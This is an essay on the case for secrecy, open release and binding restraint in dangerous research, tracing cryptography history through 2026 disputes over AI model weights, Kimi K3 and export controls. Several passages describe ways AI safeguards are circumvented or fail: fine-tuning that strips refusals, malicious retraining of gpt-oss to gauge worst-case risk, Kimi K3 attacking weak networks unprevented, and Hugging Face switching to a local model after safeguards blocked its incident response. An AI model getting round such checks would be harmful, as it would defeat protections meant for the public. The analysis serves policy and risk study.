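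Then, in 1978, the government used patent law to impose secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and on a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. An inventor who disclosed an invention under such an order could go to prison. Davida and the Seattle group protested publicly, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

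Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a less hostile arrangement. After he appealed for talks, the American Council on Education set up a study group of academics and officials. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency could request changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, was the only one to dissent. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency, suggested similar reviews for other fields, including computer hardware, lasers and crop forecasts.

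A panel of the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the physicist Dale Corson, examined the wider problem that year in *Scientific Communication and National Security*. It found that the Soviet Union had obtained a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific exchange. The Corson report advised the government to classify the work that needed secrecy and leave most research open. It allowed limited restrictions on a small grey area of fast-moving research that had direct military uses, would soon benefit the Soviet Union, and was not available to the Soviets elsewhere. The panel thought the country would gain more from staying ahead in science than from hiding its results.

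President Ronald Reagan adopted much of this advice in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, the government was to classify it. Officials could impose other restrictions only under existing laws, such as those on exports. This made it harder for them to use the kind of vague pressure that had worried Stanford.

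The best evidence for the NSA's side came out much later. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for banks and other civilian users, with advice from the NSA. Outside cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness because the designers would not explain parts of the cipher. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of attack, and DES turned out to resist it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed in 1994 that the team had known of the method since 1974. They had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publication would have weakened the American advantage in cryptography.

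For about 16 years, secrecy had therefore protected the users of DES while preserving a method that worked against other ciphers. But the Senate committee also found that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. Diffie and Hellman argued at the time that the key was too short, and in 1998 a purpose-built machine found a DES key in less than three days. The agency's two interventions looked equally suspicious to outsiders, although one made the cipher stronger and the other left it weaker.

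### What critics say secrecy costs

The most immediate drawback of secrecy is slower work. Quist finds that the Manhattan Project's strict division of knowledge caused a significant delay in at least one instance, and Wiener described three military teams that had to solve the same equation separately. Civilian scientists on the National Defense Research Committee had adopted strict divisions partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. The committee's secretary later thought that such rigid rules had been unnecessary.

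Workers can also make dangerous mistakes when their employer won't tell them about a hazard. Quist mentions an allegation that the same divisions nearly caused an accidental nuclear chain reaction at a uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

Errors may last longer when only insiders can look for them. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. More reviewers might have caught the designers' mistake, but nobody can show that they would have. The later dispute over fallout is clearer evidence. Japanese scientists analysed ash from the boat, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat used their measurements to work out that the bomb had produced far more radioactive fallout than people outside the weapons programme had thought. Outsiders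 could correct the public account only because the explosion had spread samples across the Pacific.

Secrecy also gives officials power that the public cannot check. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission memorandum told staff to classify documents about experiments on humans if their release might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Some of those experiments had involved injecting patients with plutonium without their informed consent. Publishing the facts would not have helped an enemy build weapons. The executive order on classification now forbids classifying information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely tell when someone has broken that rule.

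Countries face the same problem. The Soviet Union hid an enormous biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. If every state does its dangerous research in secret, none can easily confirm that the others have stopped.

Governments can reduce these drawbacks by giving security clearances to legislators and independent scientists, who can then find technical mistakes and illegal projects. But these reviewers usually can't tell the public what they find, and the agency they are reviewing may control which documents they see. Classification is easier to defend for a narrow technical detail, such as the dimensions of a weapon part, than for a programme's existence, its accidents or its effects on people.

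### State control of AI models

The American government has begun to restrict advanced AI without creating a category like Restricted Data. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, describes an attempt in June 2026 to keep two models from foreigners. On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run infrastructure, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the Department of Commerce required Anthropic to block access to both for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States".

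Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers, perhaps because checking every user's nationality would have been difficult. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models. For 18 days, a rule against foreign users had also kept the models from American users, including the defenders for whom Anthropic had released Mythos 5. The government could stop access so quickly only because Anthropic had not released the weights.

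Under a second policy, the government asks developers to show it their models before release. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, President Trump ordered the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA and the Treasury on 2 June to define which models pose significant cybersecurity risks. Developers of these "covered frontier models" can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order bars officials from turning the process into a mandatory licence. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also describes participation as voluntary.

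The government finished the framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before officials briefed companies on 4 August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that these briefings mostly left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to the White House asking it to release the text. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies because everyone else has to guess at the rules.

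In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework's text was still unpublished. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

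There is a reasonable case for keeping the government's exact tests secret. If they were published, a developer could train a model to pass them, and an attacker might learn which weaknesses worried officials most. That does not justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the procedure for submitting one. A small company that can't read the definition may not know that it has built a model the government wants to examine.

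The government also has its own interests in how dangerous research is used. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over what the government could do with it. Harris and Cho report that Anthropic had wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from the permitted uses of Claude. Whichever side was right, a developer that gives the state a dangerous capability may lose its say in what the state does with it, and classification would make it harder for the developer to tell anyone.

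The state has a conflict of interest in cryptography, because a secret weakness endangers the American messages that the NSA protects but helps the agency read foreign ones. Cornelißen, citing press reports, writes that the NSA has spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and keeps the results to itself. The agency's public warning in December shows that it sometimes puts defence first, but outsiders cannot know how often it keeps a weakness secret instead.

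AI companies have so far published some attacks and withheld others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described one attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected a system in real use. The secret findings from December concern cryptography that people still rely on. This approach resembles the 1985 policy, which made open publication the rule and kept secret only results that would do identifiable damage.

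### Whether secrecy works when a rival can steal

All these arguments for classification assume that the state or its contractors can keep the secret. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported doubts about security at the leading AI companies. According to a Reuters summary carried by Daily Sabah, the report cited two people familiar with the matter and placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Reuters could not verify the claim.

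The scale measures how well a company protects its model weights. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) explains that the companies' defences may stop criminals but could fail against skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against such hackers and sophisticated insiders, though it maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Anthropic's admission makes the report more credible, though the report's ratings remain unconfirmed.

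Theft can make a secret project worse than no project. Suppose a rival would need six years to develop a capability alone, but a state develops it first, and each year there is a 20% chance that the rival steals it by the end of the year. The rival then has it after about 3.7 years on average, more than two years sooner than without the secret project. The average wait is about 5.3 years if the annual chance of theft is 5%, and about two years if it is 50%.

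A secret that is at risk of theft may still last long enough to be useful. If defenders need two years to replace a vulnerable system, the 20% annual risk leaves a 64% chance that they finish before a theft. With a 50% annual risk, the chance is only 25%. December's cryptographic findings fit this pattern, because the companies need secrecy mainly while people move to new methods. A state that wants to keep an attack for spying needs the secret to last much longer, and it has a reason not to encourage the repairs that would make a theft harmless.

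The delay that secrecy provides also depends on what a thief still needs after the theft. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the atomic bomb during the war, but the Soviet Union still had to produce the nuclear material and did not test a bomb until 1949. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable computers. Someone who steals a cryptographic attack may need even less, if the method fits into a short document and runs on ordinary machines. To provide the same delay, secrecy therefore has to be much tighter for AI than it was for the bomb.

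*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, Bloomberg) reports a prediction by Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, that China would have a model comparable to Mythos by early 2027. If he is right, stealing the American model would save a Chinese developer only months. The theft would do less harm, but keeping the model secret would also achieve less.

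Moving the research into government laboratories might improve security. Intelligence agencies have vetted staff, isolated networks and counter-espionage departments that a company would struggle to match. But agencies lose secrets too. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA, including one that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA had reportedly used that flaw for years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft had released a patch in March, apparently after a warning, but many users had not installed it by May, when the WannaCry attack used the stolen tool to disable computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

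Better security would also slow AI developers. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. A company that did all this alone could fall behind less careful competitors. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, therefore wants the government to set the requirement, saying that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Such a rule would let a careful American company protect its work without falling behind domestic rivals, though it would not apply to foreign developers.

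## The case for open release

Advocates of open release think secrecy withholds information mainly from defenders. Capable attackers, they argue, usually find a weakness or build a dangerous tool without help, while most defenders hear of it only when someone publishes. Defenders are also too numerous and scattered for anyone to brief them all privately. A company can also use secrecy to hide faults in its product, and a market leader can present the exclusion of its competitors as a safety measure. If the advocates are right, suppression leaves only the least scrupulous people with the technology.

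### Locks and ciphers

People were having this argument long before computers. In 1851, during the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs took about 25 minutes to pick a Chubb detector lock, which many British buyers had thought impossible to pick. He then tried a lock that the Bramah company had displayed for decades in its Piccadilly window, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Hobbs took about 51 hours over 16 days and won the money. The public then argued about whether he had helped honest people or burglars.

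Charles Tomlinson defended open discussion in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853). He wrote that rogues "are very keen in their profession" and already knew more about picking locks than locksmiths could teach them. He argued that if a lock was weaker than its buyers believed, honest people needed to know, because dishonest people would probably be the first to use the knowledge. He also expected criticism to lead to better locks.

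Hobbs had a commercial interest in the result, since he represented an American lock maker and later made locks in London. British makers responded with improved designs, as Tomlinson had hoped. But a householder who learned that a lock was weak still had to buy a new one, while a burglar who read the same book could use the method that night. Tomlinson's argument is strongest when skilled burglars already know the trick and buyers don't, and weaker when only a locksmith working for 51 hours would have found it.

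In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs applied similar reasoning to military ciphers in *La cryptographie militaire*. He wrote that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can change, has to stay secret. An army cannot keep a machine or codebook secret for long when thousands of soldiers handle it. Replacing a whole system takes years, but the army can change a key in a day. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs's principle and now usually publish a cipher for others to attack before they trust it.

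Kerckhoffs's principle does not require anyone to publish. An agency can design a cipher that would survive exposure and still keep the design secret as a further obstacle to its enemies. The principle also assumes that a system has a key, which keeps a cipher safe after publication because readers don't have it. A method for making a pathogen more infectious has no key, so any reader who can follow it can use it. The principle is therefore a much better guide to building defences than to deciding whether to publish a means of attack.

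### The full disclosure movement

The case for publishing attacks comes from computer security. In its early years, the CERT Coordination Center collected reports of software flaws privately and normally said nothing until the maker had a fix. It set no deadline, and some makers took a very long time. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people could publicly post the details of a flaw, often with a working attack.

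In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a "Damned Good Idea"* (2007), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier argued that software companies began to fix flaws reliably only after researchers published enough detail for anyone to confirm them. Before that, companies often ignored flaws that researchers reported privately. When researchers then announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies dismissed it as theoretical and sometimes threatened legal action. Schneier thought companies treated an unpublished flaw mainly as a public relations problem because their customers bore most of the losses from an attack.

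In the earlier example of a software flaw with a 60-day repair, users were exposed for 50 days after immediate publication and for an average of about three days with private reporting. If the company instead takes 300 days to repair a flaw that is kept private, the same rate of rediscovery gives an attacker a 50% chance of finding it before the repair. The average exposure is then 75 days (0.5 × 150), so immediate publication is better than waiting. A private report with a firm deadline is better than either if it gets the repair done in 60 days. The argument for full disclosure is therefore a strong objection to open-ended secrecy but a weak one to a short delay.

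There is also statistical evidence that publication pressures companies to repair flaws. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) compared repairs before and after disclosure and found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment.

Faster repairs don't help users who fail to install them. In October 2001, after a summer of damaging computer worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre called the publication of working attacks "information anarchy" and argued that the worms' makers had used techniques researchers had published. The next year, after Microsoft had issued a repair for a flaw in its database software, the researcher David Litchfield demonstrated the flaw and released sample attack code. Six months later the Slammer worm spread around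 the world within minutes, and Litchfield recognised that its author had used his code as a template. Describing the flaw would have been enough to warn users, and the working code mostly saved the attacker time.

### What openness does to a race

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom examined whether AI developers should share their work. He distinguished openness about source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because a developer can share some of these and keep the rest secret.

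Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. A company that charges a high price for software, or keeps it secret, excludes people it could have supplied at almost no extra cost. Sharing also lets other researchers build on a result instead of repeating the work. A developer may have less reason to invest if competitors can copy the product, though companies also publish to attract good researchers and to stay in touch with work done elsewhere.

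He was much less confident about the long term. When developers share their methods, the leaders lose much of their advantage and more groups stay in contention. If advanced AI then needs safety measures that slow a project down or limit its performance, the leader may be unable to adopt them without being overtaken, as in the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

In return, openness has a political advantage, because a small group is less likely to gain lasting control over everyone else if many groups have similar AI. Someone who fears a dictator with a monopoly on AI more than an accident in a close race therefore has more reason to favour openness. Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques and goals was plausibly good on either view. Publishing a safety technique helps a developer's rivals become safer without making them much faster, unless it also improves performance.

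### The marginal-risk test

Bostrom's analysis is about the whole field, and a developer usually has to decide about a single model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a test for such decisions in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. The test has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would attack and how.
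2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs, or could occur, without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with closed models and with older tools such as search engines.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues found little evidence in early 2024 that open models had made cyberattacks much worse, since attackers already had automated tools for finding software flaws and defenders used the same tools. They found that open image models had already added considerable risk by making it much easier to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, against which victims had few defences. Most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps, often by showing that a model gave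 dangerous information without checking whether a search engine gave it too.

The test does not always favour release, because the result depends on what the open model is compared with. If a closed model is equally capable but its developer bans abusive customers, an attacker may gain a great deal from an open one. Results also go out of date as models improve, so the 2024 cyber finding is weak evidence about a 2026 model. A developer also has to test what users could turn the model into. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI researchers trained it to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the retrained model was less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model. Compared with other open models, it might slightly increase biological capability but did not substantially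 advance it.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

The debate over open release reached Washington in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to The Wire China (2026), within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking of how well models code the visible parts of websites. Moonshot at first offered the model only as a service, but promised to publish its parameters, also called weights, before the end of the month.

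Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that US officials were again looking for ways to keep such models out of the country. Its unnamed sources described four plans from the previous year. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. It had also drafted supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. Security agencies had considered an official warning, and the White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation had stopped all four plans, but some of those officials had since left.

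A ban on Chinese models would in practice have removed many of the best open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that "there's a huge overlap" between the two groups. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

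Officials' second complaint had little to do with openness. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had used American models improperly to build Kimi K3. The technique, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. A Chinese company could have built a closed model the same way, so the accusation supports penalties for improper access more than a rule against published weights.

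The evidence of danger was mixed. Shortly before the weights came out, British and American government testers released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models produced complete working exploits in 20 of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 produced none, and neither did GLM-5.2, an earlier open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. By that measure, Kimi K3 added little to what attackers could already download. But the testers found that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it access and told it to, and that its safeguards did not prevent attempts.

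### The industry letters

Two letters opposed restrictions. The start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies signed the first, dated 22 July. JP Schnapper-Casteras reports for the Atlantic Council that the letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The signatories said a ban would raise American start-ups' costs while foreign competitors kept their choice of models.

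Large companies followed on 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter organised by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and available on Microsoft's site. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They added that closed models can also be stolen, be misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that depending on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories also compared open models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet.

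Open-source software is an imperfect comparison for open model weights. Programmers can find a mistake by reading source code and send everyone a correction, but nobody can yet find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights, and people who prefer an uncorrected copy can keep using it. Outsiders can still learn a great deal from weights, because they can retrain a model, examine its internal activity and test safeguards they could not access through a company's service. They can do much of that work on a model less capable than the best.

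Many signatories also stood to gain. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to these models, and that many supporters wanted to limit the market power of OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and OpenAI signed after the letter was published. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then the only leading AI company that had refused to sign.

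### A defender that the safeguards locked out

An intrusion that month at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave supporters of open weights a new example. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the company's security team first tried to analyse the attackers' activity with leading models, using their developers' services. The analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the services' safeguards blocked because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

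Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that the choice of model drew more attention than the attack. The incident is good evidence that restricting attackers can also obstruct defenders when they most need help. Hugging Face makes its living from open models and signed the industry letter, but the failure it described is plausible. A developer could fix this failure without publishing anything, by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. That would help a well-known company more than a small hospital that has never applied for approval, and it would not help a victim who cannot send stolen passwords to an outside service. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job despite producing no full exploits in the government tests, so the case for openness here does not depend on releasing the most dangerous models.

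### Amodei's reply

On 27 July, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei opposed a ban because he thought it would address neither of his two main fears. One is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. It doesn't matter for this whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. His other fear is that someone will use a powerful model for a cyber or biological attack, or that the model will behave in ways its developer did not intend. A rule against American businesses using Chinese models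 would not prevent this, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He still thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones, because developers can hardly safeguard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them. He disagreed with the industry letter's claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where he feared that an attacker might quickly turn widely available materials into a weapon, while defenders would need years to respond.

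Amodei instead proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation. He also proposed that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, be required to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He acknowledged that the testing would have to be global to work, which would require China's agreement.

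Both sides appeal to evidence, but they disagree about what to do until it is available. The letter's signatories would allow release unless someone demonstrates harm, while Amodei would require tests first. His rule could effectively ban some open models. If the tests account for what users can do by retraining, a very capable open model may fail where an identical closed one passes. That would be reasonable if the danger is real, but it means that someone can oppose a ban on open models as a category and still support rules that block the most capable ones.

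Critics thought Amodei was protecting his business. Masnick (2026) titled his article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adding that it "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". The Decoder's report on selective bans cites a *New York Times* claim that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei's denial was about a ban on all open-weight models, so it does not directly contradict a report of lobbying for narrower limits. Anthropic loses customers to cheap open models and the letter's signatories gain from them, but neither interest shows how dangerous the models are.

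Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposed requiring any model to pass safety assessments before entering the American market, a position close to Amodei's on testing. Such a rule would change what companies host and sell, but it could not remove copies from the computers of people who ignore it.

The administration did not impose a ban that summer. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration's comments by 24 July suggested it wanted to preserve open development while taking a hard line on China. In November, bdnews24's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, described a milder plan to make American companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models. Officials had still not restricted the Chinese developers.

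### China's own debate

Many American opponents of a ban assumed that Chinese companies would keep releasing their best models, and China had strong reasons to let them. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the country is short of computing power, which the founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put at 5% of the American total. Publishing weights lets developers elsewhere improve the models and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to them. It also wins customers who would not trust a Chinese online service, since banks, ministries and the armed forces can run a downloaded model on their own isolated computers and no supplier can cut them off.

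Chinese scholars nevertheless worried that nobody could recall a model's weights once they were released. At a meeting convened by a division of the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers of basic models would only have to register them, advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and the most sensitive models would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a ban on releasing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publication changed little, since few people had the computers to run the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already had better ones.

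Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that the Chinese government had not decided whether to do so. In a July speech, Xi Jinping had both encouraged openness and called for stronger control of risks. Webster doubted that fear of domestic dissent would change the policy, because the state already monitors its internet closely. He thought a cyber disaster traced to a Chinese model, or proof that AI had helped make a new pathogen, was more likely to change it. Chinese companies were by common estimate about six months behind the American leaders, so officials could expect Americans to encounter new dangers first, which would give China time to block a release.

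On 16 October China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), developers would need a licence to export the weights of any model that had at least two trillion parameters, had taken at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or ranked among the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the training threshold, but four, including Kimi K3, had reached the size threshold. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says the rule covers models trained on "important data", which the regulator defines broadly.

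The draft treats structured access much more leniently than open release. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. Technology already in the public domain would also be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk notes that the public-domain exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, which could briefly speed up the spread of weights that the control is meant to slow.

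Some companies changed course before any rule was final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported in November that Alibaba had introduced its newest flagship model without releasing the weights. The decision may have been partly commercial, since Alibaba had also kept an earlier flagship closed and sells access through its own cloud service. Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' ability to attack computer systems. In October, the security company CrowdStrike, which had signed the July letter, said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

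### Releasing weights without the dangerous knowledge

Developers can also publish a model that never learned the dangerous material. Fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. Filtering is meant to keep that knowledge out by removing documents on the hazardous subject from the training data. An attacker who downloads the model then has to teach it the subject, which requires suitable material.

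In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering dangerous material out of training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a keyword list to find documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then a small language model to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated tasks.

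The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. That is a considerable obstacle for an amateur, but a well-funded group with the right documents could train for longer. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best when the information is hard to find elsewhere.

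These were small models, and filtering may become less reliable as models grow. A larger model can learn more from the few harmful documents that a filter misses, and may work out some of the missing facts from ordinary science. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with missed documents by confining what a model learns about a subject to one part of the network during training, then deleting that part. When some documents were mislabelled, this removed a small Wikipedia-trained model's knowledge of biology with less damage to other subjects than filtering did. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a method that removes knowledge from a finished model. Amodei cited newer research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training as a promising way to make open weights safer.

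Biology suits this approach because most users never need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Computer security is harder because finding a flaw to repair takes nearly the same skill as finding one to exploit, and both depend on ordinary programming. Ding and Anderson report that the recent Chinese models are weaker at attack and better at defence. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing attack material from training was a good compromise between cost and effectiveness, though no current method could eliminate the risk. If a developer removes too much, a security team that downloads the model after a break-in may find that it cannot identify the attack.

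## The case for restraint that binds everyone

When Wiener warned against suppression, he was thinking of scientists who stopped while industry and the army carried on. If every group able to do the work stops, nobody is left to take it over, so the transfer claim fails. Supporters of binding restraint can therefore agree with Wiener about scientists who refuse alone, but they have to explain how so many groups could reach an agreement and how each would know that the others were keeping it.

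### Joy's proposal and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, a co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made a much-discussed call for this kind of restraint in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He worried that the products of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a single engineered microbe could become billions. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, but Joy thought a small group might need only knowledge to cause mass destruction with the new technologies.

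He considered building defences instead, but expected them to come too late and to be about as dangerous as the threats they were meant to stop. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic choice, "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

Joy's model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. By his account, the country realised that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then easily copy them. On this reasoning, which reverses the transfer claim, a careful country arms careless ones by doing the research. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993, but the Soviet Union signed the first and went on to run its huge secret programme. The American decision may still have been right, since a second programme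 would not have stopped the Soviet one, but it did not get every country to stop.

In an earlier attempt, the United States proposed at the United Nations in 1946 that countries hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The plan was never adopted, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could deliver. Joy concluded that a race is very hard to end once it has begun.

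The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He agreed that the dangers were real but thought that abandoning whole fields would drive the work underground, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain anyone. "Less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would then have a monopoly on deadly expertise. Wiener had made the same argument about venal engineers rather than terrorists. Kurzweil added that nobody could cut out a field like nanotechnology, because it results from a trend towards miniaturisation across countless projects, and that a ban on bioengineering would deny treatment to people with cancer.

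Kurzweil's objection is most serious for the technologies that Joy feared, because inspectors have little to look for when a small group needs only knowledge to develop them. But a secret laboratory also relies on published results, trained graduates and commercial equipment, and a broad ban would reduce the supply of all three. Even with a monopoly, the laboratory might be years behind where open science would have been.

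The two men were closer than the exchange suggests, and disagreed mainly about how much to give up. Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He supported a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build devices able to copy themselves in the natural environment, and described a design in which self-copying devices would have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. A narrow ban gives fewer researchers a reason to break it, because it leaves them most of what they want. But people working just within its limits may be close to achieving the forbidden result.

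### The unilateralist's curse

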